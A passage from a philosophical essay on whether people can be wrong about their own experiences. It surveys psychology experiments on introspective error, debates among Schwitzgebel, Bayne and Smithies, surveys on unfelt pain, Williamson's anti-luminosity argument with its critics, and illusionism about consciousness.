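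So beliefs about one's own pain can be false, including the one people normally express by saying that they are in pain. The woman with the toothache can make her belief less likely to be false by leaving out details, such as that the pain is in a tooth or that it throbs. If she drops even the word "pain", she is left with the thought that it is like this. The demon may be unable to make that thought false, provided that her attention has settled on something. But she cannot communicate the thought to her dentist, because it uses a direct phenomenal concept, and, as Chalmers observes, no word in a public language expresses such a concept. She loses that concept when the ache fades and keeps at best a coarser one, which she may misapply the next time something hurts.

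## How often are people wrong about their own experience?

People can have false beliefs about their own pain, but this doesn't show that such mistakes are common. Since the 1970s, psychologists have run many experiments in which people are wrong about their own minds, and some philosophers conclude that introspection is a poor guide to experience. But few of the famous experiments establish both what a person believes about her experience at the time and what that experience is actually like, and a psychologist needs to know both to show that her belief is false.

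### Reasons for choosing stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a mock consumer survey in which 52 passers-by compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it had made a difference. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no introspective access to the processes behind their judgements, and that they explain their choices using general ideas about what makes someone prefer one product to another.

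These shoppers were apparently wrong about what caused their preference, though a shopper who worked along the row and favoured the latest pair each time could fairly deny that she chose by position. Nobody asked them whether the nylon felt smooth, and the result gives no reason to think they would have got that wrong. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what their current sensations are. In his 2002 book *Strangers to Ourselves*, Wilson also accepted that the 1977 argument was wrong about responses that come from conscious thinking, because people do have privileged access to the causes of those responses.

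Experiments on choice blindness are limited in the same way. The experimenter shows someone photographs of two faces and asks which is more attractive, then by sleight of hand gives her the one she rejected and asks why she chose it. Many people miss the swap and go on to give reasons. *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson et al., 2006) compared these explanations with ones people gave for choices they had really made. It used word counts and a statistical measure of similarity in meaning, and found very few differences. This is a good reason to distrust people's explanations of their choices, but someone who praises the face in her hand may well find it attractive as she speaks, even if she didn't a minute earlier.

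### Changes that nobody notices

In 1997, Ronald Rensink and two colleagues showed ten observers a photograph that alternated with an altered copy, with a brief grey blank in between. A prominent object might vanish and return, for instance, or turn from blue to red. The changes were large, but the observers often needed many alternations to find them, an effect psychologists call change blindness. They took longer to find changes in parts of the scene that other viewers had not mentioned when describing it, even though those changes covered a slightly larger area on average.

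An observer who says that nothing in a changing picture is changing is wrong about the picture, but whether she is also wrong about her experience depends on whether it changed too. Frankish (2025), in *Consciousness is not what it seems*, argues that either possibility is a problem for people who think they know their own experience with certainty. Suppose a car in a street scene turns from red to green and the viewer does not notice. If the colour in her experience has changed too, she is wrong to think her experience is the same as before. If it stays red until she notices the change, she has to notice a colour before she can experience it, whereas people normally suppose that they notice colours because they experience them.

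Frankish also gives an everyday example. Someone looks in the fridge for the pickles, can't find them, turns away, then looks back and sees the jar on the middle shelf. If the jar was in her experience the first time, it is strange that she missed it, but if there was a blank where the jar should have been, she ought to have noticed the blank.

The first half of the dilemma is less damaging than it looks. The viewer is wrong about whether the car looks the same as it did a moment ago, and she needs memory to judge that. If someone points to the car and asks how it looks now, she will presumably say it looks green. She did miss something about her experience, which is a problem for anyone who thinks experiences are self-intimating. But Frankish has not shown that she had a false belief about how the car looked at any one moment.

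He also leaves out the possibility that the car looked no definite colour while the viewer was attending to something else, and that the middle shelf looked merely cluttered, with neither a jar nor a blank standing out. Rosenholtz (2020) gives this some support in *Demystifying visual awareness*. She argues that peripheral vision preserves much useful information about a scene but loses some of what people need for psychologists' tests, many of which are hard in any case. But many people would say that the whole street looks to them to be in definite colours, and if this way out of the dilemma is right, they are wrong about that.

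*The limits of color awareness during active, real-world vision* (Cohen, Botch and Robertson, 2020) tested how much of a scene people see in colour. Participants explored real-world scenes in virtual reality while a device tracked their eyes. Only the area around where they were looking stayed in colour, and the rest gradually faded to grey. According to Science News Explores' *You don’t see as much color as you think*, the vast majority of viewers never noticed when 70 per cent of the scene lost its colour. Almost a third did not notice when only 5 per cent was still in colour.

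Most of these people would probably have predicted that they would notice, so they were wrong about their own abilities. It is harder to say whether they were also wrong about their experience. The researchers asked whether they had noticed anything strange or different, then asked more pointed questions, ending with one about colour. If the edges of the scene looked grey to them while they believed everything looked colourful, they were wrong about how most of their visual field looked. But the brain may have supplied the missing colour, in which case the edges did look colourful and the viewers were wrong only about the scene.

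Vision scientists have not settled which of these happened. *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich*, a research review, leaves open whether the visual system continually reconstructs what lies at the edges of vision. Zivsak, Mynick and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive scene memory enhances peripheral color awareness during active vision*, ask whether memory of familiar scenes explains why vision feels colourful throughout. If it does, people may have made no introspective error in the experiment that seemed to show a huge one.

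### The gorilla and the red line

In an experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, people counted basketball passes in a film while a woman in a gorilla suit walked through the game. About half of them did not report her. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, and the usual interpretation is that people have no experience of things they are not attending to. If that is right, the people who missed the gorilla were correct about their own experience when they said they had noticed nothing unusual.

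Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, challenge the usual reading of inattentional blindness with five experiments on more than 25,000 people. In the first, participants judged which arm of a cross was longer, and on the fourth trial a red line also appeared at one side for a fifth of a second. Of the 374 people in the analysis, 107 said that they had noticed nothing unusual. When told that there had been a line and asked to guess its side, 63.6 per cent of them were right, compared with the half expected by chance. In a much larger version, even the 204 people who were highly confident that they had noticed nothing did better than chance as a group. In another version, a shape crossed the screen for five seconds. The people who denied noticing it did better than chance at naming its colour and shape, though not at saying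 which side it had been on.

Three of the experiments included people who saw no extra object, so the researchers could measure how reluctant people are to say "yes". They used signal detection theory, which separates how well people can detect something from how readily they report it. Sensitivity is z(H) − z(F) and bias is −½[z(H) + z(F)], where H is the proportion of people who say "yes" when the object is there, F is the proportion who say "yes" when it is not, and z converts a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A positive bias means a leaning towards "no". In the last experiment H was 0.71 and F was 0.073, which gives a sensitivity of about 2.0 and a bias of 0.45. People could detect the object quite well but tended to say "no" when in doubt. They may have been unsure whether what they saw counted as unusual, or afraid that the experimenters would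 think they had neglected their task.

Nartker and colleagues suggest that many of these people had a degraded experience of the object. If so, inattentional blindness looks more like introspective error than it did before, because some people had an experience and then denied it. But the result is about groups, so it does not show that any particular person saw the line. Nartker and colleagues accept that the correct guesses could come from unconscious processing, though they think this less likely. The participants also answered after the line had gone, so some may have seen it and forgotten. Rensink (2025), in *Basic Characteristics of Inattentional Blindness*, still lists as an open question whether such people fail to experience the object or fail to remember it. Some participants may also have said "no" because they were unsure, without believing that they had no experience of a line.

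### Asking about the experience itself

A few studies come closer to testing beliefs about present experience. In 1993, Anthony Marcel asked people to report whether they felt that a light had come on. He told them to answer by blinking, pressing a button or saying "yes". People often answered "yes" in one way and "no" in another on the same trial, even when their vision was normal. If each answer expressed a belief about the same experience, one of the beliefs was false. But Marcel used a slight, brief increase in brightness. People also make mistakes about ordinary objects they can barely see, and those mistakes don't show that eyesight is generally unreliable.

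Surveys about dreams suggest a much larger error, but they test memory and not introspection, because nearly all the respondents were describing dreams some time after waking. From the 1930s to the 1950s, when most films were in black and white, a minority of people said they dreamed in colour. From the 1960s, most said they did. Dreams are unlikely to have changed so much, so one generation or the other was probably wrong.

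Mental images are a better test, because people can describe them while having them. In 1880, the English scientist Francis Galton asked people to picture their breakfast table. Some reported images almost as vivid as the scene, and others reported none. If these reports were accurate, one might expect people who reported vivid images to do better at tasks such as remembering pictures or rotating shapes in the mind. Schwitzgebel, in his 2011 book *Perplexities of Consciousness*, counted 21 studies that found no such relation, 10 that found one and 13 with mixed results. This is some evidence against the reports. But people can't compare their images with anyone else's, so two people with similar images may rate them differently. Rotating a shape in the mind also may not require a vivid picture of it.

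The psychologist Russell Hurlburt has spent decades trying to collect better reports of experience. In his method, descriptive experience sampling, a volunteer carries a beeper that sounds at random moments. She notes what she was experiencing just before the beep, and within a day an interviewer questions her about it, trying not to suggest answers. Hurlburt agrees that people are often wrong about what their experience is generally like. Some volunteers who are sure they talk to themselves in their heads all day find little or no inner speech in their samples. But he thinks careful interviews about particular moments can produce trustworthy descriptions.

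Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel tested this by jointly interviewing a volunteer they called Melanie, and in 2007 they published the interviews and their disagreements as *Describing Inner Experience?*. Schwitzgebel was not persuaded. He cites Melanie as one of the many people who think that a broad area of their vision is clear at once, which he believes is false, and he sees no robust scientific support for the hope that training or careful interviewing protects people from error. Neither man could compare Melanie's answers with her experience. The beeper left her less time to forget, but she was still relying on memory in the interview. If people cannot describe single moments accurately, Hurlburt's samples do not show that their general beliefs about inner speech were false.

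### Is the world better known than the mind?

Schwitzgebel rests his own case mostly on questions that readers can ask themselves, starting with emotion. Is joy always the same kind of feeling, or is it sometimes in the head and sometimes in the chest? Is there more to anger than the bodily changes that come with it? Most people find these questions harder to answer than how many wheels a car has. Schwitzgebel says his wife sometimes tells him he seems angry about having to do the dishes. He sincerely tries to tell whether he is, finds no anger, and denies it. He says he is usually wrong, because she reads his face better than he introspects.

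When Schwitzgebel asks people about their vision, most say that a fairly wide area of their desk looks sharp and detailed at any one moment. He recommends a test from Daniel Dennett, in which you keep your eyes on a point ahead and slowly move a playing card from the side towards the centre of your view. People are astonished at how close to the centre the card has to be before they can tell a jack from a queen. The eye picks up fine detail only in a region one or two degrees across, about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length. These facts concern what people can see, and Schwitzgebel admits that background knowledge might still make the rest of the scene look detailed. But when people practise attending to parts of a scene that they are not looking at, most decide that those parts do not look clear after all. He suspects that they were misled at first because, whenever they wondered whether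 something looked clear, they looked straight at it.

His third example is thought. In 2002, a group of philosophers at a summer seminar in California spent a week discussing whether thinking has a phenomenal character of its own, beyond mental images, inner speech and accompanying feelings. They then voted, 17 to 8, that it does. All of them had been able to examine their own thoughts throughout the week. Schwitzgebel thinks it far-fetched that the two groups simply had different experiences. He points out that people's livers vary in size, but nobody has one made of rubber, and that the two groups did not differ in behaviour or physiology in any way that would match such a deep difference in experience.

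Schwitzgebel concludes that people are often badly wrong about their present experience, even when they are calm and careful. He thinks they feel sure because no one ever corrects them. He also thinks Descartes "had it quite backwards" when he said the mind is better known than the outside world. Schwitzgebel is quite sure of the stacks of paper around him, and much less sure of his visual experience of them. He knows his burrito has cheese in it, but he can only describe the taste as "cheesy", and he may be inferring even that from knowing the cheese is there. On this view, people base many of their judgements about experience on judgements about the world, and they are right to, because the judgements about the world are more secure.

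Beliefs about ordinary objects, such as stacks of paper, may be more secure in everyday life than beliefs about experience, but Descartes's demon could make them false. Schwitzgebel replies that beliefs about experience could be false too, because a sufficiently skilful neurosurgeon could produce the judgement that one is experiencing red while suppressing the experience. As he acknowledges, this is in the spirit of Armstrong's argument, and acquaintance theorists can answer it in the same way. But their answer protects only judgements that contain the experience they are about, and most of the judgements in Schwitzgebel's examples do not.

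### Hard cases and easy cases

Schwitzgebel grants that it is hard to go far wrong about a really vivid pain, or about a single bright colour in the centre of one's vision, but says that judging introspection by these cases alone "rigs the game". Bayne (2015), in *Introspective Insecurity*, agrees, and adds that judging it by the hard cases alone does the same. Until someone explains why the hard cases are hard, mistakes about emotion are no reason to distrust a report of severe pain.

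Bayne also doubts that the hard cases are as bad for introspection as they look. People may be unable to say whether they feel bored, anxious or irritated because they feel a mixture that has no ordinary name. The philosophers who disagreed about thought may have used "phenomenal character" in broader and narrower senses, and may not have disagreed about their experience. Bayne holds that people who say a wide area looks clear are expressing a general belief built up over time. When they are asked about the card while it is off to one side, they do not say that it looks sharp, and they are right. They correct the general belief by introspecting, so the example can hardly show that introspection is worthless.

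The point about emotion is plausible, though it does not cover Schwitzgebel's failure to find any anger at all. The point about vision is only half convincing, because Schwitzgebel's subjects were describing how a desk looked to them as they looked at it, which is as close to introspection as most people come. A defender might say that their experience is however the desk seems to them, but that relies on the contentious version of the no-gap thesis, in which "seems" means "is believed to be".

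Bayne suggests that in the hard cases people lack a check on their judgements. Someone who judges that she is having an experience of a red tomato is usually also ready to judge that there is a red tomato in front of her. Bayne calls her introspective judgement scaffolded, because a judgement about the world supports it. If she only pictures a tomato, her introspective judgement has no such support, and he calls it freestanding. He notes that many of the least secure introspective judgements, such as those about mental images, are freestanding.

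Introspection is generally hard to check for accuracy, a difficulty called the problem of calibration. An engineer checks a new thermometer against one she trusts, but nobody has a second instrument for measuring another person's experience. Bayne answers that if a mismatch between what people report and what they can do counts against their reports, a match should count in favour. People who say they see a red tomato clearly can usually pick it up and describe it. He also cites Maja Spener's argument that people could not successfully adjust binoculars or order food in a restaurant unless they judged their own experiences accurately. Schwitzgebel has replied that it is unclear how many everyday abilities depend on introspection in this way.

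A match with the world is good evidence that reports such as "it looks red to me" are mostly true, but weaker evidence that people arrive at them by introspection. Somebody who worked out how the tomato looked to her from the fact that it was a tomato, as Schwitzgebel may do with his burrito, would pass the same tests. Defending the reports this way therefore means conceding something to Schwitzgebel, since the evidence is strongest where people could rely mostly on judgements about the world.

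### Mistakes and what justifies them

Smithies, in *On the Unreliability of Introspection*, grants for the sake of argument that people are unreliable about their own experience, but denies that this gives introspection the same standing as perception. He distinguishes two kinds of error. In a brute error, someone's evidence justifies a false belief. A person whom Descartes's demon deceives about her surroundings makes brute errors, because she believes what her experience supports. In a basing error, someone has good evidence but fails to base her belief on it. Descartes's madman, who thinks he is made of glass, makes basing errors.

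Smithies argues that introspective errors are always basing errors. On his theory, what justifies a person in believing that she has an experience is the experience itself, so she can have this justification only when the belief is true. The man who mistakes an ice cube for a hot poker has every reason to believe that his neck feels cold, but fright stops him from using it. Smithies says the same about patients with Anton's syndrome, who are blind but insist that they can see. (Some philosophers hold that these patients have no visual experience at all. If so, they may be the clearest real example of people with false beliefs about their present experience, though brain damage is what makes them possible.)

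People disagree about whether they constantly feel their shoes on their feet, even when they are not attending to them. Smithies's view has the odd consequence that whichever side is right has justification for its belief, though perhaps nobody can use that justification. He concedes that, by ordinary standards, it may be most reasonable to suspend judgement.

If Smithies is right, introspection really does differ from perception, but the difference does not make anyone's beliefs certain. The man with the ice cube on his neck cannot tell that he is ignoring his evidence, and the false belief seems as good to him as a true one. The demon could deceive people about their own experiences just by making them careless in the same way.

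### Severe pain

None of the experiments described here involved pain. Participants made mistakes about why they preferred something, what they would notice, whether a scene had changed, and what their dreams had been like. They may also have been wrong about how much of a scene looks clear or colourful at once, which would be the most serious mistake because it concerns a large and constant part of waking experience. Beliefs about mixed emotions and what thinking is like are at least doubtful. "I am in severe pain" differs from these beliefs because it concerns something that holds the person's attention, and she doesn't have to remember, compare or explain anything, or make fine distinctions, to form it.

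Schwitzgebel does raise doubts about less dramatic pains. He suggests that people may confuse mild pains with itches and tingles, and that a football player may sincerely deny that he is hurt. He even wonders whether some people with psychosomatic pain, which doctors normally regard as real pain without a bodily cause, sincerely believe they are in pain when they are not. He offers these as possibilities, not findings, and it is hard to think of an experiment that could confirm the last one. If a patient with no injury says she is in agony, groans, and cannot sleep, a doctor has no other test that would show she feels nothing.

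The same difficulty prevents anyone from confirming that such beliefs are always true. Every day, millions of people ask for a painkiller, take it, and go back to work, as one would expect if they were right about their pain. This behavior makes it very likely that people are usually right when they say they are in severe pain. It does not make their beliefs certain, because even a perfect record would leave open whether someone could be wrong.

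## Can someone have an experience and be unable to know it?

People can believe they are having an experience when they are not. They might also have an experience without knowing it. George Orwell's account of being shot by a sniper in the Spanish Civil War may describe such a case. He felt no pain until some time later, when his broken right arm "came to life and began hurting damnably". He may have had a pain all that time without feeling it, or he may have had no pain until then.

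Most philosophers would say that someone who is unaware of any pain has none. Thomas Reid wrote in 1785 that pain, "when it is not felt, has no existence". Fred Dretske held that if someone is too distracted to be aware of her headache, her head does not ache during that time. Armstrong disagreed, for the same reason that he thought beliefs about pain could be false. If a pain is distinct from the awareness of it, there could be a state just like a pain except that the person in it is not aware of it, and he saw every reason to call that state a pain. William Lycan thinks the word "pain" is ambiguous. People sometimes use it for the mind's registering of damage, which can go unnoticed, and sometimes for the conscious feeling, which cannot.

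Philosophers who rule out unfelt pains often claim that common sense supports them. Christopher Hill imagined an injured soldier who denies being in pain but has a severe pain that he cannot notice because of a fault in his attention. Everyone Hill asked dismissed this as absurd. *Unfelt pain* (Reuter and Sytsma, 2018) reports 17 surveys of over 1,600 native English speakers. One survey described badly injured patients who become absorbed in a film or a conversation and later report that they were not aware of any pain. Of 31 people, 90 per cent said that the patients still had the pain but were not feeling it. Of 47 people asked about Orwell's wound, 83 per cent gave the same answer. In another survey, a soldier named Greg is shot through the leg, tells the medic that he feels no pain, and dies soon afterwards. Of 97 people, 67 per cent still said that Greg had a pain but did not feel it.

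The answers to more general questions depended on the wording. Of 51 people, 92 per cent said that a person can have a pain that they don't feel for a period of time. But when 64 people were asked simply whether it is possible to have a pain that is not felt, only 61 per cent said yes. When 204 people chose between "all", "most", "some" and "no" pains being felt, the most common answer was "all", at 46 per cent. The wording of the stories may also have mattered, since saying that a wounded man "had no pain" can sound like making light of his wound. Reuter and Sytsma accept that it is hard to write a question that doesn't favour one answer, which is why they tried so many. Hill was at least wrong to think that nearly everyone shares his reaction.

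Reuter and Sytsma suggest, more tentatively, that ordinary speakers think of a pain as a condition of the injured body part. In response to their stories about painkillers, most people agreed that there was a pain in a woman's burnt hand while she felt nothing. If so, an unfelt pain is no more mysterious than an unseen bruise. But it is not an unknown experience, because Orwell apparently had no experience of pain in his arm while it was numb. The surveys therefore weaken one argument against unfelt pains, but they do not show that anyone has had an experience without knowing it.

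A mild headache during an absorbing film is a better candidate. If it still hurts a little while the viewer thinks only of the plot, then experiences are not self-intimating, because she has one that she doesn't know about. She can't settle the matter by checking, because checking would draw her attention to the headache. But many people find it plausible that such headaches occur, and defenders of privileged access can allow for them with the weaker claim that experiences are luminous, meaning that a person who has one is always in a position to know that she has it, even if she doesn't attend to it. The viewer would know about her headache if she turned her mind to it.

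### A cold morning

The philosopher Timothy Williamson argued in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that almost nothing is luminous. A condition is luminous if, whenever it holds, we are in a position to know that it does. In his sense, someone is in a position to know something if no obstacle stands in the way, so she will know it if she does what she can to settle the question. The person he imagines pays attention throughout, so his argument does not depend on distraction.

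Williamson's argument, which has four premises, concerns a woman who wakes at dawn feeling freezing, warms up very slowly, and feels hot by noon. All morning she concentrates on whether she feels cold, and she gradually loses confidence that she does. If the morning lasts six hours, it has 21.6 million milliseconds, and the change in how she feels from one millisecond to the next is far too small for her to notice.

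- Dawn: at the start, she feels cold.
- Noon: at the end, she does not feel cold.
- Luminosity: if she feels cold at a given moment, she knows at that moment that she feels cold.
- Margin for error: if she knows at a given moment that she feels cold, she still feels cold one millisecond later.

The luminosity premise says "knows", rather than "is in a position to know", because she is already doing everything she can to decide. (Deciding may take longer than a millisecond, but one can slow the whole process down without affecting the argument.)

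The woman feels cold at dawn, and luminosity implies that she knows it. The margin for error then implies that she still feels cold one millisecond later. She knows that too, by luminosity, so she feels cold two milliseconds after dawn. After 21.6 million rounds, the argument concludes that she feels cold at noon, which contradicts the noon premise. The dawn and noon premises only describe the case, so either luminosity or the margin for error must be false. Williamson rejects luminosity. If he is right, there is at least one moment in the morning when the woman feels cold and is attending as carefully as she can, but does not know that she feels cold.

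Williamson thought that his argument about feeling cold would also work for a pain that slowly subsides, or for seeming to see a purple patch ahead. The claim that pain is luminous covers every case of pain, so one slowly fading ache is enough to refute it, even though many pains stop abruptly. He conceded that a few trivial conditions, such as existing, are luminous, but regarded them as curiosities.

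### Safe from error

According to Williamson, whether someone knows something now can depend on what is true a millisecond later, because knowledge has to be safe from error, meaning that the person could not easily have been wrong. *Are We Luminous?* (Srinivasan, 2013) gives the example of someone who looks out of her window and correctly believes that it is raining. Unknown to her, a prankster has put up a screen outside that shows a picture of rain. She does not know that it is raining, because she would have believed it even if the rain had just stopped.

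Near the point where the woman stops feeling cold, her belief that she feels cold seems to be in a similar position. She feels cold one millisecond and not the next, but the two feelings are almost exactly alike. If she could easily have gone on believing that she felt cold in the next millisecond, when the belief would have been false, then she was too close to error to know that she felt cold even while she did.

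Berker (2008), in *Luminosity Regained*, points out a gap in this reasoning. Safety rules out false beliefs in similar cases, but it doesn't require that the content of the belief be true in all similar cases. If the woman stops believing that she feels cold in the same millisecond that she stops feeling cold, she never has a false belief about whether she feels cold. To get from safety to the margin for error, Williamson needs some reason to think that the belief might outlast the feeling.

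### Is it only the heap?

One way to fill the gap is to assume that if the woman believes at one moment that she feels cold, she still believes it a millisecond later. But this would mean that she still believes it at noon, when she is hot and firmly believes the opposite. Berker identifies this as the ancient paradox of the heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, yet removing grain after grain eventually leaves no sand. The principle about single grains sounds plausible only because "heap" is vague, and "believes" and "feels cold" are vague too.

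Some critics think that the margin premise is itself really a heap principle. Wong, whom Srinivasan discusses, derived it from the claim that if the woman feels cold now, she will feel cold a millisecond later, which plainly is a heap principle. But the margin premise is weaker than that claim. It says that if she knows she feels cold now, she will feel cold a millisecond later. As Williamson observed, its instances can't be chained together on their own, because the first half is about knowing and the second half is only about feeling. The next step requires luminosity, which lets us infer from her feeling cold that she knows she does. A person who rejects luminosity can therefore accept all 21.6 million instances of the margin premise and still agree that the woman is hot at noon.

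Srinivasan defends the premise with an assumption about human psychology, that a person who believes something in one situation is disposed to believe the same in a very similar one. Someone who sees a jar of 1,000 marbles and thinks it holds a lot would be disposed to think the same about a jar of 999, even if she never forms a belief about the second jar. Likewise, the woman may stop believing that she feels cold at exactly the right millisecond, but she could easily have gone on believing it a little longer. Safety depends on what could easily have happened as well as what did, so at the last cold moment she doesn't know that she feels cold.

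Berker objected that if one repeats this step often enough, someone could feel extremely hot and still believe she feels cold. Srinivasan accepts the result. A person might reach that state after long psychological conditioning, or because she believed a philosophical theory that led her to distrust what she feels. Such cases are very unlike the cold morning, so they don't undermine what people know on ordinary days.

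Srinivasan also shows that the argument works even if the boundary is sharp. Suppose that feeling cold meant having at least 100 units of some feeling, and that the woman now has exactly 100. She definitely feels cold, but she would be disposed to believe the same at slightly below 100, where she would be wrong. Barz, in *Luminosity Guaranteed*, drops the chain and looks only at this last cold moment, which is enough to suggest that her belief is unsafe. Williamson's argument is therefore not just the paradox of the heap, although some careless versions of it are.

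### When the feeling is the belief

Srinivasan's assumption about dispositions is plausible if the feeling of cold and the belief about it are separate things. Defenders of luminosity often deny that they are. In *Luminous Margins*, Weatherson (2004) imagines a Mr Davis, who sits reading by his window as the sun gradually warms his apartment. In Mr Davis, a single brain state is both the feeling of cold and the belief that he feels cold. When the feeling ends, the belief ends with it, so he could not have held the belief falsely.

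Weatherson thinks that a person's belief that he feels cold is safe on the best account of safety, which requires that the belief in his head could not easily have been false. It is not enough that the thing he believes could not have been false. Suppose Mr Davis guesses that 193 plus 245 is 438. He is right, and a truth of arithmetic could not have been false, but his guess is unsafe because he is bad at carrying hundreds and could easily have guessed 338. He therefore does not know the answer.

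Not everyone's mind has to work like this, and Weatherson says only that it is a live possibility. He also allows that Mr Davis may form a separate judgement about how he feels, which could be mistaken and to which Williamson's argument may well apply. Berker relies on a weaker claim, that if a person has done all she can to decide whether she feels cold, and believes that she does, then she does feel cold. Williamson's argument does not refute this claim, and Berker thinks that anyone who merely assumes it is false has begged the question. Other philosophers reach a similar result using beliefs that contain the experience they are about. Duncan, in *What It's Like To Have a Cognitive Home*, concedes that neither feeling cold nor being in pain is luminous, and defends only the luminosity of feeling like this, where "this" gets its content from the present feeling.

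Williamson had foreseen that feeling and belief might be tied together, and his main defence of the margin premise uses confidence instead of belief. On this version, a person knows something only if it is also true in similar cases where she is almost as confident of it. Suppose the woman stops believing that she feels cold at the very moment she stops feeling it. A millisecond later she is nearly as confident as before, but not quite confident enough to count as believing it, and she no longer feels cold. So, on this version, she felt cold a millisecond earlier without knowing it.

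Berker thinks that Williamson's condition demands too much. He imagines that the woman's feeling of cold falls steadily from 50 "freezons" at dawn to −50 at noon, while her confidence that she feels cold falls in step from 100 per cent to zero. She feels cold as long as the number is above 30, and believes that she does as long as her confidence is above 80 per cent. She reaches both limits at the same moment, so she is never wrong. Her confidence drops by about five millionths of a percentage point in each of the 21.6 million milliseconds. Under Williamson's condition, she is unreliable at the last cold moment because a millisecond later, when she no longer feels cold, she is still almost as confident that she does. Berker compares her to a warning light that turns red when a room gets too hot. If reliability required a sudden jump, no real light would be reliable around the critical temperature,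 because its colour takes time to change.

Srinivasan replies that the woman with the freezons is not such a good judge. If a man's confidence that a glass was at least half full always matched its level, he would be 20 per cent confident when it was a fifth full, though anyone could see that it was less than half full. Srinivasan's best example is Mirra, who sees two rows of what look like barns, one behind the other. The front row is real and the back row is fake. Mirra is 70 per cent confident that the front row is real, which is just enough for belief, and 69 per cent confident about the back row, which is not. Her beliefs are reliably true, but it seems odd to say that she knows the front row is real.

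This is persuasive about barns, because it seems to be a fluke that Mirra's confidence falls just short of belief where the real barns end, even though Srinivasan stipulates that her beliefs are reliable. But if Mr Davis's feeling is his belief, it is no fluke that they end together, and the doubt about Mirra does not obviously carry over to him. Srinivasan allows that a defender of luminosity can respond this way, by denying that the condition on confidence applies to a person's knowledge of her own feelings. The drawback is that this treats self-knowledge as different in kind from other knowledge, when the only motive may be to save luminosity. She adds that the important question is whether human beings are luminous, not whether some possible creature is. A creature whose confidence dropped straight from 80 per cent to nothing as the cold ended would be luminous, but there is little reason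 to think that people are like that.

Williamson's argument is therefore strong against the ordinary belief "I feel cold", which uses a concept that people apply in much the same way from one moment to the next. It is much weaker against beliefs made of the feelings they are about, if people have such beliefs.

### Thinking and believing

Williamson's argument works for any condition that a person can lose gradually while thinking about it. Jenkins (2018), in *Luminosity in the stream of consciousness*, argues that this leaves out much of conscious life, because some mental events and processes start and stop noticeably. When someone judges that the train is the quickest way home, the judging is over a moment later. Her situation then is as different from her situation while judging as the moment after a flash of light is from the flash. So there is no reason to think that she can know she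 is judging only if she is still judging a millisecond later.

Jenkins also gives a positive reason for thinking that judging is luminous. A person can accept a claim because she thinks it true, or only for the sake of argument, and her acceptance may count as a judgement partly because she takes it to be one. Similarly, if she forgets halfway through that she is working out how to get home, she has stopped deliberating about it. Not everyone will agree, since people say things like "I stared at the map for five minutes before I remembered what I was looking for".

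A critic could try to restore the gradual change by imagining someone who keeps judging something to be true and slowly slides into merely repeating the words to herself. Jenkins replies that if her experience is just as it is when she judges, and she takes herself to be judging, then she is judging. On this view, judging is luminous partly because it is hard to be wrong about whether one is judging, much as if thinking you were making a promise were enough to make one. Even if the reply succeeds, it applies to things people do in thought, not to sensations such as an ache that fades over an afternoon.

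Beliefs are a harder case, because people can have them without thinking about them. *Luminous, Ergo Bright Beliefs* separates the claim that believers are always in a position to know what they believe from the weaker claim, which it calls brightness, that they are always in a position to believe that they believe it. Another of Williamson's arguments, about knowledge, concerns a man who can judge the height of a distant tree only roughly. It does not apply straightforwardly to belief, because it relies on the fact that nobody can know something false, and beliefs can be false.

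The cold-morning argument could still apply, since a person's confidence in something may drop slowly until she no longer believes it. But people commonly find out whether they believe something by asking whether it is true, rather than by inspecting their minds. If a person's view of what she believes comes directly from her view of the matter, the two may change together. This is plausible when someone asks herself whether it is raining, but less so for Kate, who trusted her mother but believed she didn't because her therapist told her so.

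### Clear cases

Even if Williamson is right, the woman on the cold morning knows a great deal about how she feels. At dawn she is freezing, and in every similar situation she would also feel cold, so her belief is safe and she knows she is cold. The same goes for agony. The argument rules out knowledge only near the boundary, where the feeling is so slight that she could easily have been wrong. It does not show that she ever has a false belief about whether she feels cold. Srinivasan notes that even the man who judges glasses so badly sometimes knows that a glass is at least half full.

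In *Cognitive homelessness* (1996), Williamson argued that there is no realm in which nothing is hidden from us, though philosophers are constantly tempted to imagine one. Descartes took this realm to be one's own mind, and Wittgenstein extended it to everything of interest to philosophy. Williamson thought that people find out about their own minds, as about other things, with limited powers that sometimes fail them. Weatherson thinks that people may still have "a small home" in their phenomenal states, but regards this as an open question.

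Williamson applied the same reasoning to knowledge, concluding that someone can know a thing without being in a position to know that she knows it. Weatherson accepts the reasoning for knowledge, though he resists it for feelings. So if a woman's toothache fades slowly over an afternoon, there may be a period when it still hurts a little but she cannot know that it does, and she may be unable to tell when that period began.

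At lunchtime, when the tooth hurt badly, she knew that she was in pain. Safety requires only that she avoid error in situations similar to her own, and none of those situations includes Descartes's demon. To be certain that she was in pain, she would also have to avoid error in a situation that included the demon.

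## Can anyone be certain of having experience at all?

If Armstrong was right that a belief about a pain is distinct from the pain, someone could believe she is in pain while feeling nothing. Strong illusionists think everyone is in roughly this position all the time. On their view, the woman with the toothache has a bad tooth and firmly believes she feels an ache, but she has no ache of the kind she believes in. If they might be right, perhaps she cannot be certain even that she is having an experience.

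### What illusionists deny

The French philosopher François Kammerer defends strong illusionism. In *La conception illusionniste de la conscience phénoménale*, he accepts that people see, hear, think, love and hate, but denies that these states have the felt quality people seem to find in them when they introspect. Realists usually treat zombies as imaginary, but an illusionist who is also a physicalist holds that we are zombies. Daniel Dennett made the same claim in 1991, and added in a footnote that quoting it out of context would be desperately dishonest.

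Frankish's illusionist account replaces phenomenal character with a person's reactions. When someone sees something yellow, information about it spreads through her brain and affects her beliefs, memories, emotions, speech and even her heartbeat, and Frankish identifies the experience with the sum of these reactions. The same reactions can occur when nothing yellow is there. Someone who stares at a deep purple-blue patch for a minute and then looks at a white wall will briefly react to the wall as she would to a yellow one. When she says that it seems yellow, she is reporting that reaction. Illusionists can therefore agree that most beliefs based on the senses are true. In *Not Disillusioned*, Frankish (2016) says he may be right that he is seeing a red postbox, though he would be wrong to think that seeing it has a reddish feel.

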